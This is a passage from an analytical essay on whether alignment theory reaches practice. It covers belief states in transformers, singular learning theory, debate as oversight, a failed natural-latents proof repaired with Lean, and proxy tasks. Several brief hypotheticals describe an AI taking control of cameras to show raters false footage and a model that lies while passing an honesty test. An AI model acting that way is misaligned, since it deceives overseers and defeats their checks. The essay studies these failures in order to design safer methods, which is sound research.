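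The delay for zero-knowledge proofs is harder to measure because it depends on which application is counted. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff showed how one party can convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A year later, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had used this principle to design a way for a smart card to prove its identity. Short proofs about arbitrary computations took much longer to become efficient enough to use. Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses them to hide who paid whom, started in 2016. The delay was therefore one year to a practical design, or 31 years to the more ambitious use.

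Differential privacy was fast. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith gave an exact definition of what it means for published statistics to protect individuals. A randomised procedure $M$ meets it if, for any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

Differential privacy with a small $\varepsilon$ prevents anyone from learning much from an output about whether a particular person was in the data. The US Census Bureau used a variant of it in an online map of commuting in 2008, and later applied differential privacy to the 2020 census. The Bureau already had a legal duty to keep answers confidential, and adding random noise takes little computation. Alignment theorists have no customer with such a duty, so they should be careful about citing this case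 as a precedent.

A list of successes doesn't give a success rate, because twenty successes could be 20 out of 100 or 20 out of 10,000. To get a rate, someone would have to choose theories without regard to whether they succeeded. For example, they could take every paper from the 1985 conference where Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff presented theirs, and find out how many reached practice.

Even this count would give the success rate only as of the day she made it. In 1990, she would have counted Gallager's codes as a failure after 30 years. The list also understates delays, because it can't yet include theories that will take 80 years to reach practice. A list of successes therefore makes theory look more successful, and quicker to reach practice, than it is.

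### Belief states in transformers

Researchers have recently tested some theories in experiments on AI models. Such experiments can show whether a theory fits the models, though this is much less than changing how people build them. Computational mechanics, which the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young began developing in the late 1980s, studies what an observer must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible.

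Imagine a machine with three hidden states that moves between them at random and emits a symbol at each move. An observer who sees only the symbols can hold a belief about the current state, consisting of three probabilities that sum to one. She can draw this belief as a point in a triangle. If her belief is the row vector $\eta$ and she then sees the symbol $x$, her new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

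where $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting $x$, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. For some machines, the beliefs that she can reach in this way form a fractal inside the triangle.

A network that learns to predict the machine's next symbol ought to keep track of the same beliefs, even though it is trained only on the symbols and not on the hidden states. For *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on the output of such a machine. They then looked for the triangle in its residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. A linear projection of those numbers closely reproduced the predicted fractal. For a different machine, the network also distinguished between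 beliefs that give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones.

This prediction was risky, because that particular fractal was unlikely to appear by chance. It was also incomplete. The formula above updates the belief one symbol at a time, but a transformer's attention mechanism processes all the earlier symbols in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) changed the equations to allow for this, and then predicted in detail the attention patterns and shapes that appear inside single-layer transformers. The idealised theory was wrong about the mechanism, but engineers' knowledge of the architecture made it possible to correct the error.

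The support for computational mechanics in particular is weaker than it looks, because another field could have predicted that the network would track beliefs. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which extends the work to interacting agents, notes that several fields independently arrived at the same summary of the past, beginning with work on control in 1965. The advantage of computational mechanics is that it gives the triangle, its dimension and the update rule exactly, so researchers know what to measure.

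All this took about 35 years from the start of the theory, but only seven from the invention of the transformer in 2017. Researchers could not test the theory on transformers before then, so the shorter figure is probably the better guide to how long theorists now have to wait. The experiments used artificial data whose hidden states the researchers had chosen. Nobody can write down the hidden states behind ordinary English text, so a safety test for a real language model would need something in their place.

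### A measure of complexity for neural networks

Singular learning theory is largely the work of the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe, who developed it from the late 1990s. Classical statistics assumes that different parameter values describe different models. Neural networks break this assumption badly, because many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same thing. Watanabe used algebraic geometry to work out how Bayesian learning behaves anyway. With $n$ data points, the score by which a Bayesian learner compares solutions (lower is better) is roughly

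$$F_n \approx nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n,$$

where $L_n(w^*)$ is the average error of the best weights and $\lambda$, the learning coefficient, measures the solution's effective complexity. In a classical model with $d$ parameters, $\lambda = d/2$. In a neural network it can be far smaller, and as $n$ grows, a learner may leave a simple solution for a more complicated one with lower error.

The formula was of little use for a large network until someone could estimate $\lambda$. In 2023 Edmund Lau and colleagues defined a local learning coefficient for one particular set of trained weights, and a way to estimate it. Their method samples weights near the trained ones, favouring those with low error, and measures how much worse they are on average:

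$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right).$$

The coefficient is low if many nearby weights work almost equally well. The estimates agreed with the exact values in deep linear networks, a simplified kind of network for which mathematicians can calculate those values.

Jesse Hoogland and colleagues then tracked the coefficient as small transformers trained. In a small language model, changes in the coefficient divided training into stages that matched changes in what the model had learned, from common pairs of words to copying patterns from earlier in the text. In 2025 other researchers found that estimates of the coefficient for the Pythia models, a family of openly available language models, were closely related to how much each model could be compressed without harming it.

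These results come from real networks, but Watanabe's theorems describe an ideal Bayesian learner, while companies train networks by gradient descent, and the estimates depend on the sampling setup. Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher, has objected that even if networks do tend toward solutions with a low coefficient, the theory doesn't explain why those solutions should be the ones that work on new data. A developer who sees the coefficient jump during training also can't yet tell whether the change is dangerous, which they would need to know before acting on it.

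### Debate

Debate started from a result about what a weak judge can check. A judge with limited computing time can verify an answer in the class NP if someone gives her a suitable proof. If two players with unlimited computing power argue for opposite answers, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. The judge doesn't need to follow the whole argument, because each player can lead her to the exact step where the other is wrong.

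In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems to debate each other, so that people could judge answers they could not work out themselves. They included a small experiment in which a weak image classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59% when the pixels were random and 89% when two competing programs chose them.

Debate did not help human judges at first. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave human judges difficult reading-comprehension questions with arguments for two of the possible answers. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, and neither did adding a round of rebuttals. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. In the same year, Zachary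 Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, with weaker models as judges. The judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Debate was also clearly better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read something that the judge could not, but results were mixed on other tasks.

Hiding a text from the judge only approximates the real problem, which is a debater much cleverer than the judge. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues studied gaps in ability more directly by having models play several oversight games. When the stronger side was 400 points ahead on the Elo scale used in chess, oversight succeeded in about 52% of debates, far more often than in the other games but not often enough to be reassuring.

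Experiments with people had already exposed a problem in the theory. A dishonest debater can build a long argument with a hidden flaw, and an honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the flaw. The original theorem avoids this problem by giving both players unlimited computing power. Irving and other theorists have since proposed versions of debate for players with realistic limits, but these versions need their own assumptions. So researchers tried debate on models right away, but after seven years of work it was still uncertain whether the theorem would lead to a reliable method.

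### The time available

Forecasts of when AI systems will be able to do most of what skilled people do range from a few years to several decades. In the invented programme, the last link was a 0.5 chance that the test would be ready before the systems it was meant for. That chance depends on when those systems arrive and, as the historical delays show, on how long research takes to reach practice.

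Suppose that, if everything else works, the programme is equally likely to take 5, 15 or 30 years from now to produce a usable test. Five years would be quick even compared with differential privacy, counting the years before its definition existed. Zero-knowledge proofs needed about 30 years to reach their more ambitious use. The first four links have a 3% chance of all holding, so the chance of use depends on the forecast as follows.

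| Years until the systems arrive | Delays that are short enough | Chance of being in time | Chance of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 5 years | 1/3 | 1% |
| 20 | 5 or 15 years | 2/3 | 2% |
| 35 | all | 1 | 3% |

If these four forecasts are equally likely, the chance of being in time averages 0.5, as in the original chain, and the total stays at 1.5%. Somebody who expects AI to move fast might give them 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, which lowers the chance to about 0.27 and the total to 0.8%. Reversing those weights raises the total to 2.2%. People who disagree strongly about timelines may therefore reach totals for a theory programme that differ by less than a factor of three, unless one of them is nearly certain of a particular forecast. Their disagreement about whether the theory fits trained networks could easily matter more.

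The forecast has a larger effect on which version of the programme is worth doing. If an engineer joins the group and shortens the quickest route from five years to three, the total rises from 0.8% to 1.3% for the person who expects fast progress and hardly changes for the one who expects slow progress. Cutting the slowest route from 30 years to 25 would not raise either person's total under these four forecasts.

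Future delays may also be shorter than past ones. AI systems can already do some mathematics and programming, which could speed up the proof and the search for a faster calculation. Adoption might be quicker too, because a few companies build the most capable models and one of them could start using a test without waiting for an international standard. But the same progress in AI also leaves less time before dangerous systems arrive. If AI made both the research and the arrival of those systems twice as fast, the group would be just as likely to be late.

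## Checks that need no experiment on an AI model

The historical record gives a starting probability that a theory programme will prove useful, but funders will want to revise it sooner than 30 years later. Theorists can check some things within hours or months without experimenting on an AI model. Each check provides evidence about only some of the steps between theory and use, so a programme can pass all the easy checks while its least certain step remains just as uncertain.

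Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, sorts research by whether other people can evaluate it by experiment, by formal methods such as proof, or only by argument. He calls the last kind "conceptual", however the researcher arrived at it. Relativity isn't conceptual research in this sense, because other physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions, although it was a giant conceptual breakthrough in the ordinary sense. Carlsmith thinks people have a worse record at judging conceptual research than research they can check by experiment or formal methods.

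A critic replied that ordinary science depends on argument too. The critic had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal and found two figures, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both figures. Probably one group assumed that the cells had reabsorbed the chemical as soon as it left the gap between them. Carlsmith agreed that noticing this takes conceptual thinking, but answered that an experiment could probably settle the matter once somebody had suggested this explanation. The critic's other point, which is harder to answer, was that readers can usually check a reviewer's claim that a paper is missing something, but not a claim that nothing is missing.

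The invented programme needs all three kinds of evaluation. Other mathematicians can check its proof, but only experiments on models can show whether its assumptions fit trained networks. Whether a developer should trust a new model because it shares an old model's concept of honesty is a question that only argument can settle.

| Check | Usual cost | Correctness | Importance to theory | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
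| Numerical search for counterexamples | Hours or days | Can refute, weakly supports | Little | None |
| Machine-checked proof | Days to months | Nearly settles it, if the formal statement is the intended one | Little | None |
| Story of how a method fails | An afternoon to years | None | Some | Can rule a method out |
| Ordinary physical systems | Months | Some | Tests whether the definitions pick out anything real | Weak |
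| Reuse by outsiders | Years, and not in the programme's control | Some | Strong | Strong only if the outsiders build things |

### A published proof that failed

The best-documented example of these checks at work comes from natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent *deterministic* if it meets the redundancy condition given earlier, $H(\Lambda \mid X_j) \le \varepsilon$. They also use a weaker, *stochastic* version, in which one chunk may leave you unsure of the latent, but a second chunk tells you almost nothing more about it. For two chunks, the stochastic redundancy conditions are:

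$$I(\Lambda; X_2 \mid X_1) \le \varepsilon,\quad I(\Lambda; X_1 \mid X_2) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $I(A;B \mid C)$ is the information that $A$ and $B$ give about each other once you know $C$. Both versions also require mediation.

*Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* uses the example of a biased die rolled 2,000 times. Either half of the rolls is enough to estimate the bias to reasonable precision, but not to ten decimal places. Rounding the bias keeps the part that both halves determine and discards the rest. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that something like this always works, so that wherever a good stochastic latent exists, a nearly as good deterministic one exists too. Deterministic latents support stronger arguments than stochastic ones but are harder to look for in data.

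In April 2025, researchers offered $500 for a proof, and in August they published their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025). The problem had held them up for three or four months, and they expected basically all their later work on natural latents to build on the result. Readers congratulated them, and one posted a summary for others after reading only the recap of the problem.

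The proof relied on a step from a companion post by Wentworth and Lorell (2025), *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Throw away the value of the latent $\Lambda$ and draw a new value $\Lambda'$, using only what $X_2$ reveals about it. Once you know $X_2$, $X_1$ can't tell you anything more about $\Lambda'$, so one of the redundancy conditions now holds perfectly. They claimed that the other gets at most nine times worse:

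$$I(\Lambda'; X_2 \mid X_1) \le 9\varepsilon.$$

They measured errors by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how much worse predictions get, on average, when they use the wrong probabilities. Unlike ordinary distances, the KL divergences along a detour can add up to less than the divergence along the direct route. But when two distributions are nearly equal, KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of an ordinary distance. So they imagined revealing the latent only occasionally, say one time in a thousand, and showing a blank otherwise. This shrinks every error by the same factor, so it seemed enough to prove the claim for tiny errors. In that case, three steps of length at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ lead from one end to the other, so the total distance is at most $3\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and its square is at most $9\varepsilon$.

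The approximation requires the two probabilities to be nearly equal in proportion, and the mistake is to assume that a small difference between them is enough. Suppose two distributions give an outcome a probability of 2% and 8%. If you reveal the outcome one time in a thousand, the probabilities of seeing it are 0.002% and 0.008%. The difference is now tiny, but one probability is still four times the other, so the approximation is off by the same proportion as before.

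Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake in October 2025. According to *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Harwood and Gillen, 2026), they had planned to try for the bounty to practice these proofs, but a proof was published first. They decided to work through it and improve its factor of nine. They found the flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days confirming it. In their first counterexample, the error grew more than tenfold. In a later one, the ratio went to infinity, so no larger factor could replace the nine.

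While they were still checking, Wentworth and Lorell publicly put the chance that this was a "fundamental and fatal flaw" in a big part of their theory at more than 80%. They then proposed a general repair. Suppose you alter a distribution to satisfy one condition perfectly, and then alter the result to satisfy another. They conjectured that the total error is at most a fixed multiple of the two separate errors added together, for any conditions that can be drawn as a graph. Lorell soon refuted the most general version numerically. A narrower version survived, and they proved it after an evening's exchange with a language model. If $Q$ and $S$ are the distributions that result from imposing each redundancy condition on $P$ separately, and $R$ results from imposing one after the other, then

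$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,R) \le D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) + D_{KL}(P\,\|\,S).$$

This is true, but the failed step required a limit on the divergence from $Q$ to $R$, not from $P$ to $R$. The difference matters because KL divergence gives little weight to outcomes that are rare under the first distribution, and resampling can make those outcomes common.

By the end of October, Lorell (2025) had another repair. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* replaces KL divergence with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, whose square root is a true distance. The proof then works, and each new error is at most five times the sum of the old ones. But Lorell wasn't sure the switch was justified. There is reason to expect any good predictor to keep its KL divergence low, because KL divergence measures how much worse its predictions are than the best possible ones, so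 a correct theorem about a different measure may be less relevant to minds.

None of this told anyone whether natural latents would be useful. The guarantee about Alice and Bob never depended on the failed step, because it assumes a deterministic latent from the start. If $M$ is any latent of Bob's, the guarantee follows from

$$H(\Lambda \mid M) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid M) + H(\Lambda \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda \mid X_2),$$

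which a student of information theory can check in a few lines. Nobody learned anything that autumn about whether neural networks contain natural latents. A funder who thought the programme much more likely to affect real AI systems in August, and much less likely in October, was overreacting both times.

### Searches that find nothing

Wentworth and Lorell tested the false theorem on a computer before they published it. Their search suggested that the error grows by a factor of eight at most, close to the nine they had proved. They also found counterexamples, in which nearly all the probability fell on one outcome, but attributed them to numerical error. One of the two critics made the same assumption and spent a full day looking for the bug in his own code, although he and his colleague had already worked through the proof and felt confident of every step. They became convinced that the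 counterexamples were real only after switching to software that does algebra exactly, and later discovered that this software sometimes loses precision too.

A confirmed counterexample disproves a theorem, but a search that finds none is only weak evidence that the theorem is true, especially if the search avoids extreme cases. Lorell's repaired theorem passed his own tests on three yes-or-no variables. A reader then had an AI model write another search, which also found no counterexample, though the reader admitted to not having read the code. Both results are mildly encouraging, but the earlier version of the theorem would also have passed a similar test if the person running it had dismissed the strange cases as rounding errors.

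Numerical work can still help a theorist decide whether a broken result is worth repairing. In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood noted that two trivial deterministic latents always exist. One copies $X$ or $Y$, which works well if $X$ and $Y$ are closely related. The other is a constant, which works well if they are nearly independent. For the family of distributions that he and Gillen plotted, the best deterministic latent was never more than about twice as bad as the best stochastic one. This was a good reason to believe the conjecture even though the proof had failed.

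### Proofs that machines check and write

The conjecture turned out to be true. Lorell (2026), in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, reports that he spent about a month getting language models to write a proof in Lean, a language for mathematics in which a small trusted program checks every step. The proof shows that for any two variables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Lorell did not write the proof out in prose because he thought it unfit for people to read, and he had not gone over its details carefully himself.

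When Lean accepts a proof, a logical gap like the one in 2025 is very unlikely. But Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one the mathematician intended. One commenter raised this worry about Lorell's result. Another had independently written the conjecture in Lean before the post appeared, without AI, and showed that Lorell's proof established that version too. A third person used AI to extend the theorem to any number of variables, and noticed only later that the proof covered latents that can be worked out from all the chunks but one, rather than from any single chunk. The proof was valid for the statement as written, and they soon added the intended version.

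This leaves a person much less to read, only the statement and the definitions. In alignment theory, these are also the parts most likely to be wrong. If the invented group defines "shared concept" badly, even a correct proof about shared concepts is worth very little.

Without a formal check, AI-written proofs are hard to trust. One commenter spent about two weeks prompting a different model to prove the same result, and another week trying to formalize the proof in Lean. The model found and fixed flaws dozens of times, and the commenter gave up because they could no longer tell how much of the proof was real.

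AI systems can also produce refutations, which are often easier for people to check. A participant in the discussion wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent has to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one. Another reader's copy of Claude replied with a counterexample. Let $X$ be a fair coin and let $Y$ agree with it 90% of the time. Take a stochastic latent that reveals $X$ one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank. It mediates slightly better than a constant, and its redundancy error is about 0.005 bits. Any deterministic latent that mediates at least as well has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, a hundred times as much. The ratio grows without bound as the stochastic latent reveals $X$ less often. The participant agreed that the stronger version was false.

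Once AI systems can produce many proofs, a funder can infer less from a new theorem. A long proof used to be evidence that the theorem was true, that somebody understood why, and that they had thought it worth months of work. A Lean proof that nobody has read is excellent evidence of the first but almost no evidence of the other two. When a commenter asked whether the problem had been so difficult because a theory was missing or because the conjecture was unnatural, Lorell had no idea and hoped that a simpler proof would help. A year earlier, the result had been expected to be the foundation for everything, but the participant who had wanted the stronger theorem said that the problem did not seem particularly important to the wider agenda, and that they had used many tokens and little of their own time on it.

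The number of theorems in a progress report is becoming a poor measure of progress. Easier proofs make the proof step more likely to succeed, but even if success at that step were certain, the invented group's work would only be twice as likely to be used.

### Telling a story of how it fails

In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano describes alternating between thinking of an algorithm for training an AI safely and thinking of a plausible story in which that algorithm produces an AI that deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough for him to reject the algorithm. He doesn't need to know how likely the story is, because he wants an algorithm that works however the facts about neural networks turn out.

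Suppose an AI predicts what cameras will record if it carries out various plans, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI follows the plan with the best rating. Christiano tells a story about how this could fail if the AI understands the world better than the raters do. Some plans would quietly take control of the cameras and make them show pleasant but false footage. That footage would get a better rating than any real future could, so the AI would pick one of those plans. The story is consistent with what is known about AI, so Christiano moves on to another algorithm.

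The next idea is to give the raters AI assistants, which point out consequences they would miss. But the AI may have found its picture of the world through a huge search that nobody can divide into pieces for the assistants to examine, and then the assistants can't find out what is happening outside the cameras' view. Another idea is to search only for pictures of the world that people can understand. In Christiano's first story of how this could fail, the AI simulates everything atom by atom. He then realised that the story was impossible, since a computer can't simulate in full detail a world that contains itself. He found a version without this contradiction, in which the AI's picture is simpler than an atom-by-atom simulation but still alien to people, and went back to looking for a better algorithm.

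As this example shows, filling in the details can also refute the story. Without that step, a clever critic could reject any algorithm. Christiano admits the problem is very imprecise, because nobody has defined what makes a story plausible. The method can also reject an algorithm that would have worked well on the systems people build.

If nobody can think of a plausible story of how an algorithm would fail, the algorithm may be safe, or nobody may have thought hard enough. Christiano gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding an approach with no plausible failure story, and said that even then he would have only convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break it. Researchers would still need experiments to find out whether the safe version takes 1.01 times the resources of the ordinary one or 101 times. He expected the applied work to be orders of magnitude larger than the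 theory.

The invented group could try this in an afternoon. Suppose the new model has the old model's concept of honesty and uses it to recognise honest answers, but decides what to say in some other way. The test correctly detects the shared concept, the developer becomes less cautious, and the model lies. The theorem is still true and all five links in the chain hold, because the chain ended with the developer using the test. The group would then know that it must either show that the model acts on the concept or claim less for the test.

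### Trying the theory on ordinary things

A theory of concepts should apply to things other than AI. In *The Plan*, Wentworth says he gets feedback by checking his mathematics against many ordinary physical systems. His simplest case is again the gas, where the theory picks out the right quantities, such as total energy. It does not yet explain how these quantities relate to each other, so it gives no general way to derive a gas law from the molecules. Wentworth lists this gap among the next problems to solve.

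This check mainly helps in judging importance to theory. A definition of "natural" that works for gases, circuits and trees has probably captured something about them, and there would be strong reason to doubt it if it failed on gases. But a neural network might still represent these things in some other way.

The choice of examples can also make a theory look better than it is. Wentworth notes that nearly every technical diagram, from circuits to dependency graphs, has much the same form, and asks whether there is a deep reason. A commenter suggested instead that people can keep track of only a few interactions at once and draw only what they can follow. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C. A simulation gives the right answer, but a diagram explaining it would need an enormous number of arrows. Textbooks are full of systems that people have already managed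 to summarise, so a theory of good summaries ought to do well on them. A more informative test would use systems that people have failed to summarise, and check whether the theory correctly implies that no short summary exists.

### Reuse by people outside the programme

Outsiders who build on a result have usually spent their own time deciding that it was worth building on. How they use the result also matters. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a new proof of the main natural-latents theorem, which its author worked out as an exercise to understand the theorem better. This is good evidence that the theorem is correct and a little evidence that it is interesting. Gillen and Harwood went further and tried to improve a result. This gave them more reason to look closely than the friendly readers in August had, and they found that the result was false.

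Both examples come from people already interested in alignment theory. The evidence for importance would be stronger if a statistician with no interest in AI safety needed natural latents to solve a problem in statistics, and the evidence for use would be stronger if an engineer needed them to find a fault in a model. A programme can make reuse easier by writing clearly and offering bounties, but the reuse has to come from other people. Reuse also takes time, so its absence in the first few years is weak evidence about the work's importance or use.

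### Proxy tasks for theorists

A *proxy task* is an objective task that people can try now, where success would be evidence of progress toward the real goal. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has a rule that researchers choosing a proxy task should imagine they have succeeded at it and ask whether they would really believe they had made progress toward that goal. If not, they should find another task.

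The team learned this from its work on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activity inside a model as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, in the hope that people can understand each item. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed the original activity with a given number of items. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a lower error meant if it was still above zero, or how low it had to be. The team felt it had learned little about whether the method would provide an understandable account of a model.

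The team learned much more from tasks with an outcome it cared about. For instance, it had predicted that a classifier built from a few understandable items would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this proved mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget things, though they were good at finding the unexpected, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. The team decided to give autoencoders lower priority, and it doubts that it could have confidently made that decision from the reconstruction scores.

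Theorists have scores like this too. After Lorell published his figure of 1,771, readers using AI reduced it to 698 and then to 96, and someone opened a betting market on how low it would go. One reader asked how small the number had to be to matter, and whether 500 would be materially different from 1,771. Lorell answered that he wanted it as small as possible, because a proof close to the true value would probably reveal more about the problem. That is a sensible mathematical reason, but it leaves open what anyone could do with 96 that they couldn't do with 698.

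Two yes-or-no variables share at most one bit of information, so a constant latent, which carries no information about either, has a total error of at most one bit. For such variables, the theorem with a factor of 1,771 therefore adds nothing unless the stochastic latent's error is below about 0.0006 bits. With a factor of 96 the threshold is about 0.01 bits, and with a factor of 2 it would be half a bit. Somebody who knew how large the errors are in real data could use these thresholds to decide when to stop reducing the factor.

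The invented group needs a proxy task that tests fit, its weakest link, without involving an AI model. It could use two physics-based weather programs that different agencies have extended for decades. Nobody designed them to satisfy the theorem, and they are messy, as old software usually is. An outside engineer picks 20 pairs of internal variables. In ten pairs, both programs track the same quantity under different names and units, and in the other ten, the quantities are different but tend to rise and fall together, like humidity and cloud cover. The group has to sort the pairs without seeing the documentation, and do better than someone who only computes correlations.

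Failure would count against the theory, since trained networks are unlikely to be easier. Success might reasonably raise the chance of fit from 0.3 to 0.4, and the chance of use from 1.5% to 2%. If the group instead ran its calculation on two boxes of gas, it would already know the answer, so success shouldn't change anyone's estimate. How far a result should move an estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the theory fits divided by its probability if the theory doesn't.

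A well-known weakness of proxy tasks is that people can get better at the task without getting closer to the goal. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now". It would score very well on a test full of such confessions but miss a model that lies more carefully. The team proposes to keep looking for ways that progress on the task could fail to bring the goal closer. A reviewer of the proposal objected that the advice doesn't explain how to recognise when this has happened, and that a team could spend months on the wrong thing before noticing.

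The invented group would face this problem by its third attempt at the weather programs, when it had learned their quirks and adjusted its calculation to suit them. It could ask the engineer for new programs each time, from chemistry or economics, and settle on the calculation before seeing them. It could also leave the task until the end. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which has done successful work of this kind on models, finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result but not much help in reaching it. Leaving the task until the end would also partly address Ngo's worry about driving out curiosity. But Lindsey's team works on real models and can get an unexpected result on any day, whereas a theorist who delays the test may have only her own judgement to correct her for years.

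## How hope becomes impossible to refute, and how written forecasts prevent it

*Unfalsifiable optimism* is confidence that a research programme will eventually be useful, when no result the programme could produce would lower that confidence. Even a diligent, honest theorist can fall into it by choosing only tests that would come out much the same whether or not her theory will ever be useful.

### How far a result should move an estimate

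Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when written with odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{fit}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{no fit}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{fit})}{P(\text{no fit})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{fit})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{no fit})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the odds barely change, however impressive the result looks.

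The invented group gives its assumptions a 0.3 chance of holding in trained networks, which is odds of 3 to 7. Suppose it plans to design two toy systems and check that its calculation finds the concept they share. The group knows its assumptions and will design systems that satisfy them, so this check might succeed 80% of the time if the assumptions hold in trained networks and 75% if they don't. An outside engineer could instead train two small networks, choose 20 pairs of internal features and ask the group to work out which pairs match. The group might pass that check 60% of the time if the assumptions hold and 10% if they don't.

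| Checkpoint | Fit after success | Fit after failure | Chance of use after success | Chance of use after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy systems (80% against 75%) | 31% | 26% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Engineer's networks (60% against 10%) | 72% | 16% | 3.6% | 0.8% |

The toy check has about a 77% chance of success overall and the engineer's check 25%, so a group that wants good news before its next grant application will prefer the toy check. But the group would have to pass 28 independent toy checks in a row to learn as much as it would from passing the engineer's check once.

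Before the engineer's check, there is a 25% chance that the estimate will rise to 72% and a 75% chance that it will fall to 16%. Weighted by their chances, these average 30%, which is the current estimate. For any test, the possible later estimates must average to the current one in this way, so a researcher who says that success would encourage her but failure would not discourage her at all has made a mistake. She can reasonably say that failure would discourage her very little if success was unlikely anyway, but she has to say that success is unlikely before she sees the result. For example, a test that succeeds 5% of the time if the assumptions hold, and never otherwise, lowers the estimate only from 30% to 29% when it fails.

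### Habits that flatten the ratio

A good test can lose most of its value if people *redefine success* after seeing the results. Suppose that when the group fails the engineer's check, it can still find something in the results to call a success 80% of the time, such as three pairs that a simple correlation would have missed. The chance that it reports a success is then 92% if the assumptions hold and 82% if they don't. A funder who knows about this habit should raise her confidence in the assumptions only from 30% to 32% after a reported success. If she takes the report at face value, she will raise it to 72%. She can spot the habit by looking for achievements that nobody had named in advance.

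People can redefine a hypothesis in the same way. The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* describes possible counterexamples to Wentworth's conjecture that very different minds converge on the same concepts. A system watching a scene through a colour camera might form a concept of blue when one watching through a black-and-white camera does not, but a defender of the conjecture can reply that their senses differ. A tarantula has no concept of Bulgaria, but the defender can reply that its brain is too small. In a simple pixel game, a program that scores points for blackening the top half of the screen will probably divide the screen into top and bottom, while one that scores points for blackening the middle will divide it into a centre and a rim. If the defender then requires similar goals too, the conjecture is close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

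Wentworth replied that he would count it against the conjecture if systems with different goals or under different selection pressures failed to converge. He also expects even weak systems to pick from a set of distinct concepts, not from a continuous range. But he expects convergence only among systems with fairly general capabilities. Humans cannot see infrared light, for example, yet they found the concept useful once they became capable enough. His reply is a real commitment, but a defender could still dismiss any failure to converge by saying the system was not capable enough. Anyone who wants to test the conjecture therefore has to choose a measure of capability first.

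A change of goal is harder to judge. In 2022 Wentworth stopped assuming that researchers should aim an AI directly at human values and began to seriously consider other targets, such as making it willing to accept correction. His research hardly changed. He explained in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* that he works on bottlenecks, problems that many different plans have to solve, and that abstraction was still one. This is sensible, since someone who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 would have needed ways to measure electric fields whichever design won. But Wentworth could give the same answer after almost any surprise, so the answer is only weak evidence that his agenda survived this one. It would help to know what discovery would convince him that abstraction is not a bottleneck.

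*Deferring the test* is easy to recognise when the planned date moves back a year every year. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner worried that nobody had run a major experiment on Wentworth's conjecture almost two years after he announced the project, although he regarded it as mostly an empirical claim. Wentworth answered that he was still working out the details that could easily lead an experimenter to measure the wrong thing. He may have been right, since a failed test of a bad definition shows only that the definition was bad. But a researcher whose theory will never fit anything can sincerely give the same reason for decades. The reason is better if the researcher lists the details that remain and gives a date for settling them.

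A third habit is *explaining away unimpressed judges*. In the first version of *The Plan*, Wentworth described how a tool for measuring abstractions might transform the field, but said he did not expect other people to find this plausible yet. He later said that people would need to spend a lot of time trying and failing to solve the underlying problems before they saw why abstraction mattered. This is often true of hard subjects, but it lets a theorist count agreement from people who have studied the problems as support while assuming that any who disagree have not tried for long enough. One researcher who had studied Wentworth's technical ideas called them oversold and underwhelming. A programme can keep such judgements informative by forecasting them, as MIRI once did for reviews of its own work.

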